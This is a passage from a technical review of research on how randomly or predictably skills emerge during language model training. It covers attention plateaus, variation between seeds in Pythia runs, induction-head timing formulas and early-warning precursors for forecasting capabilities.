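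Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out the process in a simple model. The model receives *T* tokens, and only the last one matters for the answer. It has to learn both to attend to that token and to use its content. At first the token gets only 1/*T* of the attention, so its signal is weak and the model learns slowly how to use it. Training also barely shifts attention towards the token, because attending to it doesn't yet help, so the loss stays on a plateau. As the model learns to use the token, attending to it helps more, and more attention strengthens the signal. Each improvement speeds up the other until the loss drops sharply.

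In simulations, the length of the plateau was almost exactly proportional to *T* × √*d*, where *T* is the length of the context and *d* is the number of values that represent each token. Doubling the context therefore doubled the plateau, while repeating the important token shortened it. An ordinary two-layer transformer showed the same trends, though the effects differed in size. Doubling the context lengthened its plateau by about 74%.

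Every run of the simple model starts from the same point, so the model explains the plateau but not why seeds differ. The differences could come from random starting weights, because self-reinforcing growth magnifies small initial advantages. If the useful signal grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 1,000 steps, a run that starts with a tenth as much signal as another reaches any given level about 2,300 steps later (1,000 × ln 10 ≈ 2,300). If the same growth takes 10,000 steps, the gap is about 23,000 steps. On this account, harder patterns would have both longer waits and a wider spread between seeds.

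Experiments that alter attention support the idea that attention is the bottleneck. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Multiplying the attention on the right tokens by ten shortened the plateau, and cutting it to a half or a fifth made the plateau longer. They also fixed the attention weights and the token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) at their trained values and retrained everything else from a random start. The model then learned much faster, with no significant plateau. Starting with trained embeddings alone, or with trained versions of the layers that process each token separately, didn't have this effect.

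Gopalani and Hu also found that attention moved gradually towards the right tokens while the loss was barely falling, so a run can make progress during a plateau. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* says that the timing of emergence varies greatly with the starting weights, but that emergence is not a coin flip at each moment of training. There may therefore be precursors, which are measurable signs of progress that appear before a run's outputs improve.

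Baherwani and colleagues used a method called patching to look for the same bottleneck in the Pythia models. They ran the same prompt through the first checkpoint that had a skill and the one just before it. They then reran the earlier checkpoint with one head's attention pattern replaced by the pattern from the later checkpoint, leaving the earlier checkpoint's weights unchanged. They did this for every head and ranked the heads by how much each replacement raised the probability of the right answer. Replacing up to 16 of the top patterns together recovered most of the later checkpoint's advantage. In the 410-million-parameter run, replacing the patterns of two heads was enough.

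Patching shows that better attention patterns were most of what the earlier checkpoint lacked. It doesn't show that attention was all the model had needed to learn, because the rest of the network may already have learned its part by then. Testers can't use patching to predict when a skill will appear, since it requires attention patterns from a checkpoint that already has the skill.

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed tasks that have one. In the linear-map task, the model receives 16 random bits and must output 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each output bit has its own set of three, which stays fixed throughout the run. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, and a model that has found only one or two of the right three can't predict the output bit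 any better than before.

The loss stayed flat for long stretches between sudden drops, and each drop coincided with the model learning to predict one output bit. In one case, two attention heads went from almost uniform attention to the right pattern between training steps 2,500 and 3,000. Different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times. When the researchers biased every head towards the right inputs, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

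The task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the inputs, which is also when there are the most possible patterns (12,870 for eight of 16 inputs). With 32 inputs, models almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one input or on all of them. Training thus behaved rather like a search through possible patterns. In a second task, each output depended on only three neighbouring cells in an earlier row, but longer rows still slowed learning. With 512 cells per row, no model made progress in 10,000 steps, but adding a bias towards the correct cells shortened the plateau to about 100 steps.

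### Larger models as more chances

If training is a search, a larger model may succeed sooner because it searches in more places at once. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) made this argument about simpler networks before the work on Pythia. The paper trained a network to learn which *k* of *n* switches control a light bulb, when flipping any one of those *k* changes the bulb's state. As in the linear-map task, finding some of the switches does not help until the network has found them all.

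They proved a limit on the probability of success, δ, for a simplified form of training. For the hardest choice of switches,

δ ≤ 2*rT* / (τ² × *C*(*n*, *k*)),

where *r* is the number of parameters, *T* is here the number of training steps, τ is the error in each training update and *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* switches from *n*. More examples reduce τ, so 1/τ² grows roughly in line with the amount of data. A small network with few examples and little time can therefore succeed only by luck, while more parameters, data or steps all raise the limit.

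Edelman and colleagues then trained about 200,000 networks, varying the width from 10 to 100,000 neurons and the dataset from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and learned in fewer steps. A few neurons happen to start with weights that make the right switches easy to find, and a wider network is more likely to contain one of them.

The seed matters most when a network has a middling chance of containing at least one neuron with a lucky start. If each neuron has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a start, the network's chance is 10% with 100 neurons, 63% with 1,000, and above 99% with 5,000. As a model grows, it would eventually become nearly certain to learn any one skill, but it might still have only middling odds of learning a harder one. Developers are most interested in skills that their latest models can only just learn, and if this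 argument is right, those skills should vary most between runs.

Each attention head may give a transformer another chance to learn a capability. Baherwani and colleagues found that adding heads lowered the final loss on both of their synthetic tasks. A model of fixed width could still learn the linear map when they divided it into 128 heads of the smallest possible size, but heads that small slowed learning considerably on the other task. Extra layers didn't help with the linear map, and models with eight or twelve layers failed to learn it within 10,000 steps. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor measure of how many useful chances a model has.

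### From one prompt to a dangerous capability

The Pythia experiments used single prompts partly because different prompts gave different emergence times even within one run. For the repetition task, Baherwani and colleagues compared the 16 most important heads for different prompts in seven of the models with 410 million parameters. The sets overlapped almost five times as much as random sets would. The researchers suspect that a model learns one general mechanism but learns to apply it to different prompts at different times. If so, the score on a test with hundreds of prompts could rise gradually even though the answer to each prompt changed suddenly.

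Runs can also look alike on a broad benchmark, as the Pythia runs largely do, and still differ on a capability that needs every one of several skills. Suppose a benchmark covers 100 independent skills and half of all runs gain each one. Most runs will have between 40 and 60 of the skills, so their total scores will look fairly similar even if they have different skills. But if an attack requires ten independent skills, and 90% of runs gain each one, only 35% of runs will have all ten. Real skills are rarely independent, so both calculations are rough.

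Changing the training recipe also alters the distribution of when a capability appears across runs. In a small trial with four seeds, Baherwani and colleagues trained models briefly on artificial sequences before ordinary text. The models then tended to learn some tasks earlier, such as completing repeated words, but not continuing numbered lists. A developer who had measured the spread for one recipe therefore couldn't assume it would be the same for the next.

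Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated skills. None of the experiments on seeds and attention included reinforcement learning. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* offers slight evidence that it may increase the variation. In that paper's preliminary reruns, reinforcement learning was less stable from run to run than training on another model's guidance.

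## The view that training runs mostly repeat each other

Two runs of the same recipe usually end with very similar benchmark scores. Researchers who emphasise this think that the recipe largely determines when abilities appear, and that the seed shifts the timing only slightly. If so, a developer could use the checkpoints of one run to estimate roughly when abilities will appear in the next. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the same Pythia runs in which Baherwani and colleagues saw skills appear at random times.

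### Fifty Pythia runs

The Pythia family originally had one run at each size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more at each of the five sizes that Baherwani and colleagues later studied, for a total of fifty runs at those sizes. Every run used the same code, settings and collection of text. The seed changed the starting weights and how the software shuffled documents and packed them into training sequences.

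Runs of the same size followed much the same course. Their benchmark scores began to rise around step 1,000. Over the next 9,000 steps, linguistic information, such as parts of speech, became much easier to read from the models' internal states. After step 10,000, each model's answers gradually moved closer to its final ones.

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs whose final scores were more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size, on four benchmarks where every model beat guessing. They found only two among the fifty runs, and both had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. Both models had 410 million parameters, the largest of the five sizes, so a fifth of the runs at that size went wrong.

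They also sorted the checkpoints into five states, using statistics such as the size and spread of the weights. The two outliers departed from the usual sequence of states long before their benchmark scores worsened. But they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably, which leaves little time to act on the prediction.

### A formula for when copying appears

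The most precise evidence that the recipe sets the timing concerns induction heads. These are the attention heads, described earlier, that find a matching place earlier in the text and copy what came next. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters, using many different batch sizes and context lengths. They also examined six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In each model, they measured how strongly the best head attended to the right token in a repeated random sequence, and recorded the step at which this attention began to climb steeply. Over 35 models, the step was roughly

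*U* = 574,000 / (*B*⁰·³⁷ × *C*⁰·⁶²),

where *B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* is the number of tokens in each sequence. Multiplying by *B* × *C*, the tokens per step, gives the number of training tokens:

*N* = 574,000 × *B*⁰·⁶³ × *C*⁰·³⁸.

Doubling the batch size therefore makes induction heads form after about 23% fewer steps but about 55% more tokens. If a developer changes the batch size but keeps the old estimate of when they form, the estimate will be wrong in both steps and tokens, too late in one and too early in the other.

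The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and adding model size didn't improve the fit. Aoyama and colleagues also trained models with six of the combinations of batch size and context length, using three seeds for each. On average, induction heads appeared after about 20,000 steps in the slowest combination and about 800 in the fastest, a 25-fold difference. Within a combination, the standard deviation between seeds was only about 2% to 16% of the mean.

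The training text mattered too. In an experiment with artificially sampled text, Aoyama and colleagues controlled how often a repeated token was followed by the same token as before. When this happened only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed. Longer contexts contain more repetition, which may be why the heads formed after fewer training steps when contexts were longer. In the simple model of Zucchet and colleagues, however, longer contexts lengthened the plateau.

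*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found the same regularity in five public Pythia suites with 70 to 410 million parameters. All five had almost no copying ability after 1.07 billion tokens and strong copying ability at the next checkpoint Howe examined, after about 2.1 billion. The suites share a batch size and a context length, so the formula predicts the same timing for all of them. However, the two checkpoints are at steps 512 and 1,000, so one model could have taken almost twice as long as another without any visible difference. Each suite also had only one run.

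The formula is also less exact than its correlation suggests. For Pythia's settings (*B* = 1,024 and *C* = 2,048), it predicts induction heads at about 0.8 billion tokens, but Howe found almost no sign of them at 1.07 billion. Although the formula fits very different recipes, its estimate for Pythia is too low by a quarter or more.

Howe also trained 30 tiny transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. All of them learned to copy, the fastest by step 5,650 and the slowest by step 7,400, which is 1.31 times as long. That spread is modest compared with the effect of changing the recipe.

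The simpler heads that attend to the previous token also appear at similar times across runs. Trott (2025) examined nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* and found that these heads tended to appear around step 1,000, somewhat earlier in larger models. Their position within the network varied more between seeds. A monitor that tracked one particular head would therefore need recalibrating for each run, even if the skill emerged at the usual time.

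Copying is a favourable case for this view because almost any long text contains repetition, so every run gets constant practice from the start. The experiments don't show that the recipe controls the timing of skills that rarely come up in training text.

### Benchmark scores in larger models

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) repeated a much larger run. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each and saved 21 checkpoints per run. The models had different starting weights but saw the same data in the same order. For each of five benchmarks, the table gives the average final score and the standard deviation between runs, the latter averaged over the checkpoints.

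| Benchmark | Task | Average score (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose a sensible continuation | 70.08 | 0.21 |
| TriviaQA | Answer factual questions | 42.69 | 0.45 |
| ARC Challenge | Answer school science questions | 39.71 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | 11.89 | 1.11 |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths problems | 4.10 | 0.41 |

These differences were small, and on most benchmarks they were well below the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions. Relative to the average score, though, the spread was about 0.3% on HellaSwag and 10% on GSM8K, so scores varied most, in relative terms, on skills the models had barely begun to learn. This may not reflect real differences in skill, because low scores are noisier in relative terms and HumanEval has only 164 problems.

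On MMLU, the collection of exam questions, all ten runs scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, with a standard deviation of 0.57 points. Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the same mixture of text, and its score jumped at around 800 billion tokens, on a continuous measure as well as on accuracy. The ten smaller runs had stopped long before that. Their scores were similar because none had gained the ability to answer questions in this format, so the similarity can't show whether they would have gained it at the same time.

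Keeping the data in the same order may have hidden some variation, but perhaps not much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares small groups of training runs of 300-million-parameter models. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied, nearly as much as the 0.0082 when both varied.

Results from other repeated runs are more mixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores within 0.5 points of each other, but their scores on one grammar test, BLiMP, differed by up to 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports much larger differences in accuracy on several benchmarks over eight seeds, even with a fixed data order. Its models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion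 tokens. HellaSwag scores were relatively stable there too, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have concluded that seeds hardly matter.

A developer can estimate some of this variation from a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, a study from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a run also varied more between runs. Some benchmarks varied more than others when the starting weights changed, and the fluctuations accounted for 82% of those differences. For data order, the figure was 86%. On ARC Challenge, accuracy ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints.

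This shortcut works for the final score but not for the emergence time. If a model fails every question at every checkpoint, its score doesn't fluctuate, whether other seeds would also have failed or half of them would have succeeded.

### Stable averages can hide unstable skills

Van der Wal and colleagues also checked whether runs with similar accuracy gave the same answers. They compared each run with one reference run of the same size, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

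κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, possibly because the untrained models shared wrong default answers. By step 10,000 it had fallen to about 0.5, where it stayed.

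If two models choose each of four options equally often, they agree by chance on 25% of questions. A kappa of 0.5 then means they give the same answer on only 62.5% of questions. Some disagreements are probably trivial, as when two options are almost equally likely and a tiny difference determines the answer. Still, equal accuracy doesn't mean that two models have learned the same things.

Averaging can explain how the same Pythia runs look stable on benchmarks and random on single skills. Imagine a benchmark with one question for each of *n* unrelated skills. In any run, each skill appears at step 50,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 10,000 steps, and its timing is independent of the others. (The figures are invented, and the timings follow a normal distribution.) At step 50,000, a run has each skill with a probability of one half, so the standard deviation of its score is

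√(½ × ½ / *n*), or 50 percentage points divided by √*n*.

The average score rises by about 4 points per 1,000 steps at that stage. A run that is 5 points behind the average is therefore about 1,250 steps late.

| Skills in the benchmark | Standard deviation of scores at step 50,000 | Standard deviation of the step at which a run reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 10,000 steps |
| 25 | 10 points | about 2,500 steps |
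| 100 | 5 points | about 1,250 steps |
| 400 | 2.5 points | about 630 steps |

With 400 skills, the runs would appear to have almost the same timetable, even though any particular skill would typically emerge about 14,000 steps (√2 × 10,000) apart in two runs.

Averaging smooths out luck only if luck on one skill is nearly uncorrelated with luck on another. If having one skill at step 50,000 had a correlation of just 0.1 with having any other, the standard deviation of scores on the 100-skill benchmark would be about 16.5 points instead of 5. Stable averages are therefore good evidence that a seed rarely speeds up or slows down everything at once, though they are weak evidence about when any single skill emerges.

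Direct evidence for this pattern comes from image recognition, where runs take little enough compute to repeat thousands of times. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks with the same recipe and different seeds. Their accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. But 36.2% of the networks recognised one particular image and 60.7% recognised another. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would recognise both images, and 21.83% did.

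When Jordan trained networks for a sixteenth as long, their accuracy varied about two and a half times as much as it would have if their errors were independent. Some of these briefly trained networks were better overall than others. If language models behave similarly, checkpoints from early in a run could differ more in overall ability than finished models do. This is uncertain because these image networks saw the same examples many times, unlike most language models.

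Baherwani and colleagues interpret their results as support for the "quantization model" of neural scaling, a theory in which language models learn many separate skills abruptly and the sum of these jumps looks smooth. Averaging may also explain the conflicting results on copying. Howe scored copying over repeated random sequences and found that it appeared at a predictable point in training. Baherwani and colleagues tested one prompt at a time and found that the timing varied. These results are compatible if the recipe determines when the general mechanism forms, while a model's first use of it on a given prompt depends on chance.

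Averaging helps some dangerous-capability tests more than others, depending on what they contain. Anthropic's Firefox test uses 50 categories of crash, which should average out some of the chance differences between runs. But if every exploit needs the same difficult step, which the model either can or can't do, the 50 categories are more like a test of a single skill, and the score could jump at a different time in each run.

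### Does variation shrink as models grow?

Even if single skills are unpredictable in small models, larger ones might behave more consistently, as the Pythia models did on the repetition task.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied whether runs also become more alike in their predictions. They took five seeds at each Pythia size and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of models. If the models give the next token *s* the probabilities *p*(*s*) and *p*′(*s*), the divergence is

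Σ *p*(*s*) log[*p*(*s*) / *p*′(*s*)],

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero when the predictions are identical.

Little changed until about step 16. The models then grew rapidly more alike until about step 256, as they all learned how common each token is. From there to about step 2,000 they grew less alike, though all were still improving, because they were starting to use context in different ways. After step 2,000, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ones ended training about as different from each other as they had been at the start.

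Predictions converged across seeds for common tokens and for grammatical words such as "the", but predictions of rare tokens ended up further apart than they had been before training. Text about building weapons or exploiting software is a small part of a general language model's training data, so the average convergence may overstate how similar two models are on dangerous subjects.

Runs of larger models aren't always more regular. Van der Wal and colleagues recorded when each run moved between the five states of its weights. The timing of these transitions varied between seeds by at most about 1,600 steps at 160 million parameters, but at 410 million the first three transitions each varied by more than 20,000 steps, even without the two outliers. The researchers don't explain why. The transitions describe statistics of the weights and may be unrelated to particular skills. Zhao and colleagues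 likewise found that widening some of their counting models made success less likely over a range of sizes.

Following one skill across model sizes can also hide how much the seed matters. If Edelman and colleagues' argument about lucky starts carries over to language models, the seed matters most for skills that are only just within a model's reach. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50% of small models, 95% of medium ones and 99.9% of large ones learn a certain skill. Suppose also that 1%, 50% and 95% of models at those sizes learn a harder skill, and that a still harder one first reaches 50% in large models. For the first skill, the role of chance almost disappears with scale, but at every size only half of models learn the newest skill. A new dangerous capability may well be one of those newest skills.

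This is an argument, not an experimental finding, and it could fail in several ways. If each new generation of models is much larger than the last, most skills may go from nearly impossible to nearly certain in one step. Reinforcement learning may teach a skill to models that missed it in pretraining. And some dangerous capabilities may depend on broad competence, so that a model that lacks one skill can succeed by using another.

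### Repeating a run near the frontier

The most direct way to settle this would be to train a near-frontier recipe several times with different seeds and give every run the same dangerous-capability tests at the same checkpoints. This would give a rough estimate of *F*(*t*), the share of runs that have a capability by step *t*. If the runs crossed a threshold within one testing interval of each other, developers could safely use the previous run to predict when the next would cross it. If they crossed it many intervals apart, that prediction would be of little use, even if the runs had similar average scores. Testing each run again after reinforcement learning would show whether the later stages narrow or widen the gap.

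A few repeats would give only a rough estimate of how much emergence times vary. If the times follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about half to six times the measured value with three runs, and 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. The same uncertainty applies to the small spread that Aoyama and colleagues measured with three seeds for each combination. A few runs could still be informative if one gained a capability very late or not at all.

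Such experiments are rare because the computation they require grows so quickly with model size. Ai2's twenty 1-billion-parameter models took 23,000 GPU-hours to train, or about 1,150 each. A run with 10,000 times as much computation would take about 11.5 million GPU-hours on similar hardware, and each repeat would take as many again and probably produce a model no better than the first. Heineman and colleagues consider seed variation too expensive to measure at large scales, and Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters for the same reason.

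Restarting a large run several times from a saved checkpoint, with the remaining data in a different order each time, would take less compute than repeating the whole run. The copies would share their early history, so they would probably differ less than fresh runs do. But the experiment would directly test how much the rest of that run could vary, which is mostly what a developer with a checkpoint wants to know.

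Researchers could also learn more from existing runs. Madaan and colleagues' 210 checkpoints would show whether individual skills appear at different times in models with 7 billion parameters, about 17 times the size of the largest models Baherwani and colleagues examined. But van der Wal and colleagues point out that those checkpoints aren't public.

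## The view that each run shows early signs of its own

Researchers who look for precursors accept that the same skill may appear at step 6,000 with one seed and at step 7,000 with another. But they think each run's weights change in measurable ways beforehand, so a tester who examines the weights could tell whether the skill will appear early or late.

### Progress behind a flat score

Evidence for hidden progress first came from tiny networks. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a version of the light-bulb puzzle described earlier, in which the answer depends on a few positions in a string of random bits. With most designs, the error barely changed for a long time and then fell quickly.

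Training could have been a random search for the right positions, or it could have been making steady progress that didn't show in the error rate. If the search was random, nobody could forecast when a run would succeed, because a run that had failed for 10,000 steps would be no closer to success than a new one. Some runs would also succeed much earlier than others. There are 19,600 ways to choose three positions from 50. If a run tried one of them at random at each step, the median run would need about 13,600 steps, but one run in twenty would succeed within about the first 1,000.

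Barak and colleagues timed a million runs and found no such early successes. Runs that began with the same weights took about the same time to learn, even when they trained on different random examples. The differences in timing between seeds therefore came largely from the starting weights. For simplified networks, the researchers proved that training gradually strengthens the weights on the right positions. They also proved that one such network has an error of at least 49% for almost all the time before it succeeds.

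Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found hidden progress in grokking too. They worked out that small transformers do modular addition by representing numbers as positions on a circle. To add 50 and 60 modulo 97, for instance, a network can turn by the angle for 50 and then the angle for 60, ending at 13 because a full turn leads back to 0. Once they knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it existed at each checkpoint. During training, the networks first memorised the examples, then gradually built the circle mechanism, and finally removed the memorised answers. The mechanism was already growing while the score on unseen sums was flat.

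Researchers typically derive such progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models. The measures are therefore little help to a tester who is waiting for a skill that no model has yet.

### Induction heads and the part that forms first

The best-understood precursor in language models belongs to the induction head, described earlier. Suppose a text contains "the cat", continues for a while, and then reaches "the" again. A model can predict "cat" in two stages:

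1. In an early layer, a previous-token head looks one place back from each token. At "cat", it records that the token before was "the".
2. In a later layer, the induction head works at the second "the". It searches for a token with the record "preceded by *the*", finds "cat", and makes "cat" a more likely next token.

The induction head can't find the right place until the previous-token head has written its output there. But a previous-token head can be useful by itself, because two tokens together often predict the next one better than the last token alone. Training can therefore reward it before any induction head exists.

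Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, observed this order in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They tracked the local learning coefficient, λ, which is lower when the weights can change more freely without raising the loss. Roughly, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ. Plateaus in the curve of λ divided the run into five stages. The model learned which tokens tend to follow which, then learned common longer phrases, then formed previous-token heads, and then formed induction heads.

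*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one seed of this model, the stage with the previous-token heads ended at step 9,000 and the stage with the induction heads at step 17,500. Three more seeds developed in a very similar way. But the stages describe a run that has already happened. Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries by smoothing the curve of λ and looking for places where it levelled off, and they didn't test whether one boundary could predict when the next would come.

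### Forecasting individual runs

Howe tested this with the 30 tiny transformers mentioned earlier, which learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The training language repeated passages at varying distances, so a model couldn't succeed by always looking a fixed number of tokens back. Howe counted copying as emerged when a model's advantage on repeated tokens reached 2 nats (about a sevenfold gain in the typical probability of the right token) in two consecutive tests. The alarm triggered when a first-layer head's previous-token score, a measure of its attention to the token before, reached 0.10.

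The alarm came a median of 975 steps before copying emerged, or about 15% of the time a run took to reach that point. The alarms also went off in almost the same order as the runs learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). A rule based on the training loss, with the best possible threshold chosen afterwards, had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the jump as it happened. Howe therefore argues that anyone who reports a forecast's correlation should also report its lead time.

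The models became slightly better at copying before the jump, but the timing of this improvement had almost no correlation with the timing of emergence (−0.03). In these runs, a tester couldn't have used a finer score on the outputs to tell which run would learn first.

Howe turned the alarm into a forecast with a range, using half of the 30 runs to set the range's width and the other half to test it. For three further tests, Howe fixed the rule and published it before training the new models.

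| Test | What had changed | Forecast of when copying emerges | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | Only the seed | A 300-step window | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | A different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind test | A new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm | 5 of 5 |

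The rule changed before the third blind test because Howe had found training recipes for which the old one failed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and emergence 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The ratio of the alarm step to the emergence step was much steadier. Over 80 runs, whose emergence times differed by up to a factor of three, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the way to emergence, so copying typically emerged at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. If the same ratio held for a large run and an alarm went off on day 50, the skill would be expected around day 60, with a forecast range of day 55 or 56 to day 68.

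The ratio rule carries over to more recipes, but it is less precise. In the original 30 runs, a typical alarm came around step 5,500, which gives a predicted window from about step 6,100 to 7,500. That window is almost 1,400 steps wide, while the fastest and slowest runs were only 1,750 steps apart. Someone who already knew the usual emergence time for that recipe would learn little from it. The rule is more useful after a change of recipe, when the usual time is unknown. But five successes out of five are compatible with a method that is right only 55% of the time.

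Public models trained on real text support the order of events but provide little evidence about the ratio. Howe found that previous-token heads formed before copying in seven sets of checkpoints from Pythia and OLMo, Ai2's family of open models. In one OLMo-2 model, the previous-token head had formed by 1 billion training tokens, when the model could not yet copy. The model could copy at the next checkpoint Howe lists, at 21 billion tokens, so the warning could have lasted anywhere from hardly any tokens to almost 20 billion.

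### False alarms and failed transfers

A warning is only useful if it doesn't also appear in runs that never gain the skill. To test this, Howe trained models that couldn't learn to copy, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had a single layer. The warning appeared in none of the 15 blocked runs that accompanied the original 30. But the previous-token heads didn't form in these runs either, although Howe had expected them to. The current token alone was enough to predict the next one in the language used for training, so a previous-token head was useful only for copying.

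Howe then built a "trap" language in which the previous token did help with prediction. All ten blocked runs in this language set off the alarm, some as early as step 650, though none could learn to copy. The precursor was part of the mechanism, but it had formed for another reason. Ordinary text is probably more like the trap language than the original one, since looking back more than one token helps a model predict phrases such as "in front of".

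A stricter alarm, which required the previous-token score and a slight improvement in copying to appear at the same test, solved this problem. In the trap language, it gave no false alarms in ten blocked runs. In ten runs that did learn to copy, the order of the alarms exactly matched the order of emergence, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Neither signal was reliable alone, as the copying signal also gave brief false alarms in two runs. Across all the experiments, the right version of the alarm for each language gave no false alarms in all 33 blocked runs. By the earlier calculation for zero successes, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 9%.

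Howe's earlier work on grokking had more failures. It used 466 runs on modular arithmetic and images of handwritten digits, and in many of them changes to the training had shifted the time of generalisation by up to a hundredfold. On ordinary digit runs, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay. But the forecaster failed when Howe changed how the overall size of the weights developed, because it had relied on that size to avoid false alarms. A simpler probe still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms on runs that only looked promising.

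Thresholds fitted on either arithmetic or digits didn't work on the other task. In one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5%, because blocked runs showed more signs of progress than successful runs showed before generalising. Another probe at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in new blocked runs in a follow-up test. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training rather than signs that generalisation was near.

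That last probe belonged to a family of spectral indicators, which are attractive because they don't require anyone to know the mechanism. They measure how a model's internal activity is spread over different directions. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, used the normalised entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ / log *d*,

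where *d* is the number of directions and *p*ₖ is the share of the variation that lies along direction *k*. *H* is 1 when the variation is spread evenly and 0 when it lies along a single direction. In ten seeds of a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, *H* fell below about 0.61 before the model generalised, by 1,020 steps on average. Artificially keeping the activity spread out delayed generalisation, so the measure seems to reflect something that matters.

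Truong and colleagues also fitted a formula for the time remaining, which gave a forecast 12,370 steps ahead on average. Its 95% range was plus or minus 6,000 steps, so a forecast of 12,000 steps meant between 6,000 and 18,000. The critical value was different for another task (0.655), and in a simpler type of network the entropy collapsed but the network never generalised. A tester who used the indicator on a new skill wouldn't know which threshold to use, or whether crossing it meant the skill would emerge.

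In a 2026 paper, *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning*, Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer derived related spectral warnings for four kinds of sudden transition. Howe points out that they reported no lead times or false-alarm rates, so nobody can tell from their results how well the warnings would work as forecasts.

### Steady build-up or a lucky attempt

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, proposes a theory of why a precursor should predict a skill's timing at all. It borrows from nucleation, the process by which a crystal starts to grow once enough molecules happen to line up. Dong treats a capability as a circuit of *K* parts, usually attention heads, that is worth almost nothing until every part works. Circuits form at a rate

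*J* = *N* × ν × σ(*c*) × e^(−β*K*) − *D*.

Here *N* is the number of places in the network where the circuit could form, ν is how often an attempt occurs during training, and σ(*c*) is the push from the training data, which depends on the share *c* of relevant examples. β is the difficulty each part adds, and *D* is the rate at which training breaks circuits up. If the precursor is one of the *K* parts and the other factors are equal, the average wait for the whole circuit is e^(β(*K* − 1)) times the average wait for the precursor.

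An induction circuit combines previous-token heads with induction heads, which form later. From five Pythia models, Dong estimated that induction heads took 1.241 times as long to form as previous-token heads. Dong then used this ratio to forecast when induction heads would form in six other models, based on when their previous-token heads formed. All six forecasts were within 25% of the measured time, and the median error was 5%. An OLMo model had a ratio of 1.244, and Howe found a similar ratio of 1.19 using a different threshold. A forecast that needed only one attention score at step 512 had a median error of 12.8%.

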